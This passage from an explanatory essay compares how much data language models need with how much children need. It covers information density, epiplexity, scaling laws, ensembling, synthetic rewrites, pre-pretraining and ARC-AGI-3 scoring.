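World knowledge is harder to judge. The networks score poorly on EWoK, which could mean that they learn slowly from their text or that the text doesn't contain the answers. Children's stories and film subtitles seldom mention that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, because the audience has seen it happen. The BabyLM results don't show which is the case, and the video experiments have hardly tested this kind of knowledge.

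Models trained on so little text fail most clearly at in-context learning, which means learning a task from the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to replace some of the fine-tuning tests with prompts, but found that the models could not reliably learn tasks that way. They cite earlier research in which the circuits that support this ability formed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 19 to 38 times BabyLM's larger data limit, and even ten passes over a dataset of that size would provide only about half of the lower figure.

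This matters more to the argument about general intelligence than the grammar scores do, because learning in context is the kind of efficient learning that Chollet and Sutskever value. Language models have so far needed billions of tokens to acquire that ability, while a child who has heard a few million words can already learn a board game from a friend.

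## How much text teaches compared with images, video and sound

Counting words leaves out nearly everything a child sees and touches. Counting bytes, the units of computer storage, would include it, because computers can store any kind of recording as bytes. But a model usually learns much less from a byte of video than from a byte of text. People often explain this by calling text "information-dense", but the phrase has several meanings, and text isn't denser than video in all of them.

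### Predictable letters and predictable pixels

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how hard it is to predict. One bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails. Identifying one of 26 equally likely letters would take 4.7 bits, but English is far more predictable. Taking word frequencies into account lowers the figure to about 2.6 bits a letter, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that a reader who uses all the preceding text needs only about 1 bit. Computers usually store each English letter in 8 bits, so about seven-eighths of a plain text file is redundant.

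A sound recording takes far more storage than text for the same words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use Shannon's estimate to calculate that a listener gets about 13 bits of information a second from a talk given at the recommended pace of 160 words a minute. A standard digital telephone line carries the same speech at 64,000 bits a second, nearly 5,000 times as many. The rest of the signal captures the speaker's voice and the noise of the room. Some of that matters, such as a sarcastic tone, but most of it doesn't help listeners follow the talk.

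In a photograph, the pixel next to a white one is probably white too, and in a video, most of each frame repeats the one before. High-definition video takes up about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression, but streaming services can send it in about 5 million, mainly by sending what has changed and dropping detail that viewers rarely notice.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of AMI Labs, argues that a model needs redundancy in its data to learn by prediction, according to a summary by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*. If one video frame gave no clue to the next, a model could learn nothing by trying to predict it.

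### Size, unpredictability and structure

Someone who calls data dense may be referring to its size in bytes, its entropy (how much of it a learner could not have predicted) or its structure (the patterns a learner can pick up and reuse). Two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in entropy and structure.

| One megabyte of | Entropy | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| The letter "a" repeated | Almost none | Almost none |
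| Coin tosses | One megabyte | None |
| English prose | About an eighth of a megabyte | A great deal |
| Uncompressed photographs | A lot, mostly the exact shades of pixels | Some |

A recording of radio static can take up as much storage as a lecture and is harder to predict, but a listener learns only that it is static. Estimating how much a dataset can teach therefore requires measuring its structure.

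Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to do this. Imagine sending a dataset to someone in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that predicts the data, then use its predictions to send the data itself in shortened form:

length of message = length of program + length of shortened data

A more elaborate program takes more bits to send, but it can encode the data in fewer bits. The best program that runs within a fixed amount of computation is the one that makes the program and the encoded data together shortest. Finzi and colleagues call the length of that program the dataset's epiplexity, and the length of the encoded data its entropy for a learner with that much computation. For coin tosses, the best program is a single line that gives heads and tails equal odds, so the epiplexity is close to zero. For a large collection of English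 text, the best program is much longer and includes grammar and facts.

The limit on a learner's computation determines what counts as structure for it. An encrypted message is noise to anyone who lacks the key and cannot break the code. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a learner with unlimited computation could work out perfect play from them. AlphaZero had limited computation, so it had a great deal to learn from its practice games, and its networks had tens of millions of parameters. This helps explain how a model can learn from synthetic data even though a program made all of it.

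Very similar programs can produce very different amounts of structure. Finzi and colleagues took a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, and applied one of three simple rules 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned the first rule's pattern almost at once and made no progress on the second. They kept improving as they trained on the third, which was the only rule that produced data with high epiplexity.

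### Estimating the structure in text and pictures

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and track how their errors fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's average error is 6 bits a token over the first million tokens, 4 over the second, 3.2 over the third and 3 from then on. The excess over its final error is 3 million bits for the first million tokens, 1 million for the second and 0.2 million for the third. The total, 4.2 million bits, estimates how much structure the model learned. The total is zero for noise, because the error never falls, and tiny for a very simple pattern, because the error falls so quickly.

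They also used a more rigorous method, which trains a second network on data that the first generates and estimates the total by adding up how much their predictions differ. This method typically gives figures several times lower but ranks datasets in much the same order.

They used this second method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grey pictures, with models of up to 160 million parameters. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three.

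For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues turned to published scaling laws. In these laws, the part of the error that comes from having too little data is (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of tokens and the constants D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. Adding up the extra error over a whole dataset gives, for a learner with unlimited computation:

structure = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

Text has a β of 0.285 and a D₀ of about 1.5 billion. The table shows the formula's results for a trillion tokens of each kind of data. "Coded" means another network first replaced small patches of the image or video with entries from a fixed list.

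| A trillion tokens of | Structure (gigabytes) | How many times more text has |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 | |
| Coded pictures | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Coded video | 0.9 | 12 |
| Pictures, pixel by pixel | 0.2 to 0.6 | 18 to 68 |

Coding probably helps because it removes fine detail, leaving the model to learn larger features. Video has less structure than images coded at the same resolution, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to repetition between frames.

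These figures support the premise that text is exceptional, but they compare tokens, and a token can be part of a word in one dataset and a single pixel in another. In the smaller experiment, each token was one letter or one pixel, so a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high had as many tokens as about 200 words. A camera also produces tokens far faster than a writer does. By the formula, a thousand times as much video would contain about seven times as much structure, which is still less than the text. But a thousand times as many coded pictures would contain 20 to 50 times as much, which is more than the text. Both results extrapolate the scaling laws well beyond the experiments they are based on.

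When the fall in a model's errors is used to estimate how much data teaches, the estimate is higher if the model learns slowly, and models reduce their error on text slowly. Text could therefore score lower with a more sample-efficient learner, even if that learner learned just as much from it.

Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

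### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun uses a count of bytes to argue that the usual comparison between children and models is the wrong way round. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun compares the child's visual input with the text used to train a language model, which is 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child has received more than 50 times as much data, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the model's text. In Le's copy of the calculation, LeCun gets the 20 million bytes a second by allowing 10 bytes a second for each of the million nerve fibres in each eye.

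He has also given a figure about ten times lower for the child. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version in which all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes and the child has seen about the same amount, so the child no longer has a large lead. The lower figure works out at a little under one byte a second for each fibre.

Neuroscientists' estimates differ far more than LeCun's do, partly because the brain discards so much information between the eye and the cortex. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits a second, which for two eyes is close to LeCun's higher figure. They assume unusually strong stimulation, so this is an upper limit. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's own activity, estimates that only a million bits a second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the main input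 layer of the visual cortex. The table multiplies each rate by 16,000 waking hours.

| Where one counts | Bits a second | Bytes by age four | Compared with LeCun's 2 × 10^13 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensing cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 1.2 × 10^16 | 580 times as much |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun) | 160 million | 1.2 × 10^15 | 58 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7 × 10^12 | About a third |
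| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7 × 10^10 | 1/280 |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10^7 | 1/280,000 |

Text would shrink too under the best possible compression. The Chinchilla scaling law implies that even a perfect model could not predict about 2.4 bits per token, so 10^13 tokens would compress to about 3 × 10^12 bytes. The child may therefore have received hundreds of times more data than the model or much less, depending on where one counts the data and how far one compresses each set.

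The last row of the table uses a different kind of measurement. Zheng and Meister estimate that people's senses gather about a billion bits a second, but that people act on only about 10, a ratio of 100 million. A fast typist produces 10 characters a second at about 1 bit each. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so they take in roughly 12 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the result of a task a person removes each second, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing because the text stays the same.

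The rate at which people learn may not be 10 bits a second, since they may learn from things they don't act on at the time. Zheng and Meister anticipate this objection and point out that even memory champions store only about 5 to 18 bits a second. They also discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match what they saw. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

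The kitten example is less convincing, because a general fact about the angles of lines is unusually easy to summarise. Learning to recognise an aunt's face or predict how a towel will crumple must take many more bits. Memory contests test deliberate recall of arbitrary sequences, which is unlike most of what a child learns. Still, people can recall very little of what reaches their eyes, which is a good reason not to count all of LeCun's 10^15 bytes as information a child learns from.

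### People who learn without sight

Blind people receive none of LeCun's 10^15 bytes, yet they can become programmers, lawyers or scientists. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books. In a comment on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes argues that any table comparing people's sensory data with a model's training data should include blind and deafblind people. He adds that it should count the pictures used to train leading models, which LeCun's sum leaves out.

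In Brodsky's article *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers, "For blind children, it's touch." Touch certainly teaches a child a great deal about shape, weight and movement. But LeCun doesn't give a byte count for touch there, and he needs one to support his claim that people learn from more data than models do.

Blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require sight, so a child doesn't need an enormous visual dataset to develop it. This also makes the human advantage in sample efficiency look larger. A sighted child who has had 50 times as much data as a model may not be an especially efficient learner, but if a blind child reaches the same general ability with far less, most of that data can't have been necessary.

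But this doesn't prove that text alone is enough. A blind child still moves around, handles objects and hears them fall, which all give meaning to words. Keller had seen and heard for a year and a half before her illness, and could touch things all her life. We also can't tell from her case how much she learned and how much she inherited, and a network without the same inheritance might need much more data.

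LeCun concludes from his count that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The count doesn't show this, though he may be right.

### Why text teaches so much

Someone who describes an event in writing has already decided which parts matter, named them and often explained why they happened, which leaves the reader less to work out. In Brodsky's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell observes that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. A textbook gives them in a few lines, but a model that learned only from video would have to find such laws for itself.

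The form of text also makes it easier to learn from. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls working for at least ten years on networks that predict video. He was surprised when simple prediction worked so well for text. He attributes this to a language having a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail isn't predictable from the earlier frames. If a ball might bounce left or right, a model that has to produce one picture tends to produce a blur between the two.

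LeCun's solution, which he calls JEPA, is to predict a summary of the next frame instead of the picture itself. One part of the system turns each frame into a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable detail, and another part predicts the list for the next frame. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The system could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same summary, so its designers have to prevent that.

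When people describe something in text, they have already summarized it. "The kettle is boiling" leaves out how the water looks and sounds but keeps what someone making tea needs to know. This may be why skills learned from text transfer to so many other tasks. Finzi and colleagues note that pretraining on text has helped with controlling robots, proving theorems and forecasting, while pretraining on images or video has not usually brought such broad gains.

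Video's disadvantage may be partly temporary, however. Finzi and colleagues' figures come from networks that predicted every pixel or coded patch. Coding alone increased the measured structure of pictures several times over, and a better way of summarising frames might increase it further. Networks trained on head-camera video can already learn to recognise many objects without any text.

### What descriptions leave out

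A description is useful because it leaves things out, but the writer has to decide what to leave out before anyone asks a question. Someone who reads "Six mugs of coffee on a table" can't find out which mugs are steaming. People don't retain most of a scene they see either. Zheng and Meister suggest demonstrating this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table, though the guests can check whatever they missed by looking again.

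Questions about such details are still hard for leading models to answer reliably. The Google study *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of each question.

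Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. The 73% depends on how many of the questions involve pictures, so it isn't the share of mistakes that are visual in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues also wrote each original question so that at least one of five models failed it in trials, which means the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

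Other tests gave similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging which way an object faces, 41% to missing things that the picture only implied, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle, and only 5% to faulty logic. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the failures were not random. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

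These results fit the idea that models learned much of what they know from descriptions that omit visual detail, but they don't establish it, since the models had also trained on pictures. The mistakes could also occur because the network that turns a picture into tokens loses fine detail before the rest of the model can use it. Reasoning couldn't recover that detail, which would explain why extra reasoning helped so little. If so, developers might be able to fix such mistakes with a better picture-reading network, without collecting more data.

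## How far extra computation can replace data

A developer who has run out of suitable text can still use more computation on the text already collected, most simply by training a larger model. People who expect this to help often point to the brain, which is far larger than a language model and learns from far less language. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues at Q Labs count each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, as one parameter, and estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens. That is 500,000 parameters for every token, while the standard advice for language models is one parameter for every 20 tokens. They conclude that current networks are about ten million times too small for their data.

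### The most that size alone can save

The standard advice comes from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A and B scale the errors caused by too small a model and too little text, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

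Patel used this law for his rough limit on how much text a larger model can save, and the formula gives a more exact one. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can double the model only by halving the text. At the best balance, a small shift in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The error due to size is then b/a times the error due to data. An infinitely large model has no error due to size, so its error due to data can be 1 + b/a times as large before the total is back where it started. Because that error varies as 1/D^b, the developer can divide the amount of text by

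(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The law's exponents differ between studies. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024, and Qin and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own, much smaller models.

| Fit | a | b | Most that size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected (2024) | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

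All three figures are close to Patel's factor of ten, and much of the saving comes from the first increases in model size. With the corrected exponents, a model ten times larger than the best-balanced model needs 3.5 times less text, and a model a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less. The gap between models and people is a factor of 50,000 or more, so size alone would close very little of it.

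The calculation assumes that the developer starts from the best balance of model size and data, but many developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. From that starting point, the formula implies that extra computation could cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100, but most of that saving would come from reversing the choice to keep the model small.

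The calculation also assumes that every token is new, which is false once a developer repeats text. According to the formula, cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the cut raises the loss more for larger models. The most important assumption is that the training method stays the same, but better methods change the result.

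### Training on the same text many times

Kim and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 200 million tokens, about as much language as Vegesna and colleagues think a person learns from. This makes the experiments a fair test of the argument from brain size.

With the usual settings, making the model larger helped only up to a point. A model that reads the same text many times begins to memorise incidental details, such as the surname that follows a certain phrase in one news story. This memorising, called overfitting, keeps lowering the error on the training text but eventually raises it on new text, and a larger model can memorise more such details. Even after Kim and colleagues chose the best number of passes through the text for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

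They fixed this with a much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, which happens more for patterns that many documents share than for the details of one. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the two largest models did best at 3.2. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, following the curve

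loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves the error that a still larger model could remove, so the benefit arrives quickly and then runs out. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is already below 0.04. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would make it practically zero, but the loss would still be 3.43.

The model with 1.4 billion parameters was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the usual recipe, and an infinitely large one would be an estimated 2.29 times as efficient. On this evidence, a brain-sized network trained this way would hardly be more sample-efficient than one that runs on a laptop. However, the estimate comes from a curve fitted to only four model sizes, and the brain has about 70,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters.

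Vegesna and colleagues still expect much larger networks to be useful. Their scaling law adds a penalty for overfitting and a bonus for averaging several models. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10^29 operations, the optimal number of parameters under their law, counting every model in the average, is about 7,000 times the number under Chinchilla's. That budget is a thousand times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The law is also a guide to the best use of a given amount of computation, which is different from how much text the larger networks would save.

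### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain by training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues to the next word. In a report on a football match, both the score and the reporter's tone might suggest that "defeat" comes next. A single network tends to rely on whichever clue it learned first, while an average of several networks can use all of them. Consistent with this, the best averages came from models that had each read the text more times, and with weaker weight decay, than was best for a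 single model. These settings lowered the estimated limit for models with 300 million parameters from 3.34 to 3.27.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 |

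All rows except the first are extrapolations. The five models that Kim and colleagues actually averaged for their best result had a factor of 3.75. Because a loss can be hard to picture, researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 3.75 is a perplexity of about 43, and a loss of 3.17 is a perplexity of about 24.

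Running an average of eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had eight models write new text and trained one small model on it together with the original text. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging in a model an eighth of the size. More surprisingly, when a single model wrote the new text, a second model of the same size trained this way outperformed the first. The first model's text contained no new facts, but training on it seems to work partly like averaging the two models.

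Kim and colleagues used some of the same methods to reach their factor of 17.5 for further training on mathematical text. Smaller batches raised the average score to 34.5%, repeating the text then raised it to 35.8%, and averaging eight models raised it to 40.6%. Averaging therefore accounted for nearly half of the ten-point improvement over ordinary training on the same text. Strong weight decay did not help.

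### The Slowrun record

In the Slowrun contest, people compete to reach the lowest loss using a fixed set of 100 million training tokens. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the first entry, in February 2026, was a model with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay. Training took 47 minutes on eight H100 chips, cost about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402. An average of eight such models reached 3.264 the next day.

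Entrants then improved the network's design, trained for longer and taught each new model partly from the previous one. By 23 April, they had cut the loss to 3.001, using 32 chips for 68 hours. A separate track allows only an hour on eight chips, and its record at the end of April was 3.195. The entry in the unlimited track used about 270 times as much chip time to reach a loss 0.19 lower.

The team behind *q0*, published in June 2026, found a more economical way to produce many models to average. The method has three parts:

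1. **Collecting copies from one run.** The training program makes large adjustments to the parameters, then smaller and smaller ones until the model settles, and saves a copy. Large adjustments then push the model towards a different solution. The cycle takes two passes through the text, so a long run yields dozens of copies without starting again from random parameters.
2. **Teaching each copy from the last.** After "The cat sat on the", the text supplies only the word that actually came next, perhaps "mat". The previous copy also gives some probability to "sofa" and "floor". Each new copy learns from both the text and these probabilities.
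3. **Learning how much each copy should count.** A short calculation on text that none of the copies trained on gives each one a weight. It often favours copies that are mediocre on their own but correct the mistakes of others. When limited to eight copies, it chose only two of the eight that were best individually.

After 256 total passes through the text, this method reached a loss of 3.003, while eight separately trained models reached 3.048 with the same number of passes. Without the second part, the loss was 3.028. A larger run with 480 copies and 960 passes reached 2.987, which gives a data-efficiency factor of 12.9.

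That factor can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the baselines differ. It is relative to nanochat, a simple open-source training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, while Kim and colleagues first chose the best model size and number of passes for their baseline. The eight separately trained models already had a factor of about 10 relative to nanochat, so the new method multiplied that by about 1.3, using nearly four times as many passes.

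The loss of 2.987 appears to be the lowest published for the contest. In October, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* a recipe that lowered loss by more than 0.15 on the same amount of text, a 14% fall in perplexity. But they compared it with earlier rules for choosing settings as models grow, so the improvement doesn't establish a new record. Their main contribution is a set of formulas for choosing weight decay and other settings from small experiments, which they checked at up to 12 times as much computation.

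The best Slowrun models are still weak by ordinary standards. The largest version of *q0* answered 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a school science test where guessing gets about 25%. It scored 68% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gets about 50%. A teenager who has heard a similar amount of language would do much better on both, but has also seen and handled many of the things the questions describe.

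### Rewriting text to get more from it

Computation can also turn a small amount of text into more. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents and had a Llama model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of originals and rewrites, and tested it on ordinary web text.

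The rewrites lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times as many original documents. Two ways of joining the generated text into one long document, a "megadoc", worked better:

- Placing all the rewrites of a document one after another, with the original at the end, raised the factor to 1.64.
- Splitting the original into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

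The advantage of megadocs over separate rewrites grew from 0.02 in loss with four generated texts per document to 0.07 with 32, partly because a model can train on megadocs more times before it overfits. The order also matters. A rewrite usually contains less detail than the original, so predicting the original from its rewrites is harder than the reverse. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model learns more from the harder task, as Finzi and colleagues found with chess games written with the final position first.

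Meta had trained the Llama series that wrote the new text on about 75,000 times as much text as the small model's originals contained, so some of the gain may come from knowledge the larger model passed on rather than from sample efficiency. However, the synthetic text helped more capable models more, which would be surprising if it only supplied knowledge they lacked. But nobody has shown that a model trained on 200 million tokens could write useful rewrites for itself, because models at that scale can't reliably follow instructions.

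This weakness doesn't matter to a company that already has a large model, which it could use to expand a small collection of company manuals or old engineering reports. The weakness matters mainly for the comparison with people, who don't grow up learning from a model trained on internet text.

### Practising on patterns before language

Some researchers avoid this problem by first training a model on data that contains no language. They hope it will learn general skills, such as tracking long-range connections, and then need less text.

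One source of such data is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. A single rule sets every cell's next symbol from the symbols around it. To produce training data, a program chooses a random grid and a random rule, applies the rule for a number of steps and converts the result into a long string of tokens. It discards grids that settle into simple patterns. The model is trained to predict these strings before it is trained on text. Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that training on 164 million of these tokens first lowered the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%.

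In October 2026, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* re-examined this result and several similar ones. Alexander Stern, Tim Rocktäschel and their co-authors first repeated a version of the automaton experiment and found a 5.4% improvement. Then they changed the range of random starting values for the model's representation of each token. Both models improved, but the one without automaton practice improved more. The difference between them disappeared, so the original gain had depended on poor starting values.

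Practising first on automata or on strings of matching brackets helped when it was added to the usual training on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with the improved starting values. With a billion tokens, the advantage was gone. When total computation was fixed, the practice never lowered the loss on text, even with only 100 million tokens available, and rereading the same text was a better use of the computation.

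Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the patterns once they started training on text. Mixing in the patterns throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' language. The skills may be of little use for text, or text may teach them just as well, and the experiments are consistent with both explanations.

A more ambitious method has the model find its own practice material. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), two networks start from random parameters. One writes short programs in a very simple computer language, and the other tries to predict the bytes that each program prints. Cowsik and colleagues reward a program if learning from its output would move the second network's parameters in a direction similar to its recent progress. Output that the network can already predict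 would hardly move them, and random noise would move them in unrelated directions. Rewarding programs just because their output is hard to predict would favour noise, from which the network can learn nothing.

The second network became steadily better with practice at predicting English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, although it had trained on none of them. It improved much faster than a network that practised on programs drawn from a fixed distribution. Cowsik and colleagues did use samples of web text and DNA to choose some settings, so the method wasn't completely independent of natural data.

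Stern and colleagues did not test self-play, and their criticisms may not apply to it, because its programs change as the learner improves. But a network can't learn from random programs that Paris is in France or that "chien" means "dog". Self-play could at best replace the part of training that teaches general prediction skills, and a network would still need text for the rest. The steady improvement also doesn't show how much less text the network would need if it were later trained on text.

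### Whether the savings multiply

If methods like these saved data in independent ways, their factors would multiply. Some combinations come close. Kim and colleagues estimate that a very large model with strong weight decay has a factor of 2.29, and that averaging many such models multiplies this by 2.26, to reach 5.17. Megadocs still helped when several models were averaged.

The gains from other methods overlap because the methods correct the same problem. Xu and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words and had seemed to need less data than ordinary models. With 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Hiding words had helped mainly by preventing overfitting, which strong weight decay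 did just as well. Adding some hidden words to the training of ordinary models that already had strong weight decay helped only as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. Similarly, training a model on text written by an earlier copy of itself did not add to the benefit of averaging.

It is also unclear whether the savings would hold at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that they would. But Qin and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law by counting each token of repeated or rewritten text as some fraction of a new one, and found that the fraction falls as models and datasets grow.

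Their fitted formula gives an upper limit on how much repetition can help. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens of data per parameter, unlimited repetition would help about as much as four more datasets of the same size. For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same ratio of data to parameters, it would help about as much as 0.6 of an extra dataset. Rewritten text loses its value even faster, and they predict that it would not help models with 7 billion parameters or more. These predictions go far beyond the largest model they trained, which had 600 million parameters, and they used a fairly small model to rewrite the text.

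The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Qin and colleagues compare repeated text with new text, while Kim and colleagues compare a good way of repeating text with an ordinary one. As models grow, repetition could become less useful with both methods, and the better method could still outperform the ordinary one.

There is also some evidence that the methods work outside language. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), another Q Labs team reports factors of up to 56 for molecules and 24 for DNA and crystals, using much the same recipe as for text. These are larger than any factor for text, but each is measured against an established method in its own field, so they may partly reflect weaker baselines.

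A generous estimate for text assumes that the best results are fully independent and hold at any scale. Multiplying *q0*'s factor of 12.9 by 1.8 for megadocs and 1.3 for hidden words gives about 30. Even if the gap between models and people is only 50,000-fold, a gap of nearly 1,700-fold would remain.

A 30-fold saving in data would still be valuable to developers. The datasets behind notable models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year when Villalobos and colleagues made their projection, and at that rate the saving would postpone a shortage of text by almost four years. But it would take a lot of computation, since *q0* needed 960 passes through its text to get less than half of that saving.

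## How quickly trained models learn something new

Pretraining may continue to need thousands of times more text than a child encounters, but a developer does it only once for each model. If the trained model could then learn any new game, language or job from a few examples, present methods might already meet a requirement that general intelligence learn from little data, at least if we count only the data used after pretraining.

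A trained model can learn something new in context, or in its weights through further training. Models have become very quick at some kinds of in-context learning, but they still learn new facts slowly through training.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning within a task is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It replaces the puzzles in earlier versions of ARC with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a program that plays these games, 25 games are public, with 183 levels in total, and the organisers use 55 more for their own tests and another 55 for a competition. Later levels are harder and combine the rules of earlier ones.

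The score counts how many actions a player needs, including those it spends finding out how the game works. For each level that the AI system finishes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the middle one among first-time players who finished that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI system 100, which earns the system 1%. A system that beats the human figure can earn extra, but *VISTA* (2026) notes that the official scoring program caps each level at 115%. For a level that takes a person 10 actions, the scores would be:

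| Actions the AI system takes | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |
| Never finishes | 0% |

Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level with twice as many actions as a person would score only 25%. A factor of two is tiny compared with the gap in pretraining. A low score could therefore mean either that a system learns a little more slowly than people or that it fails to learn most of the games.

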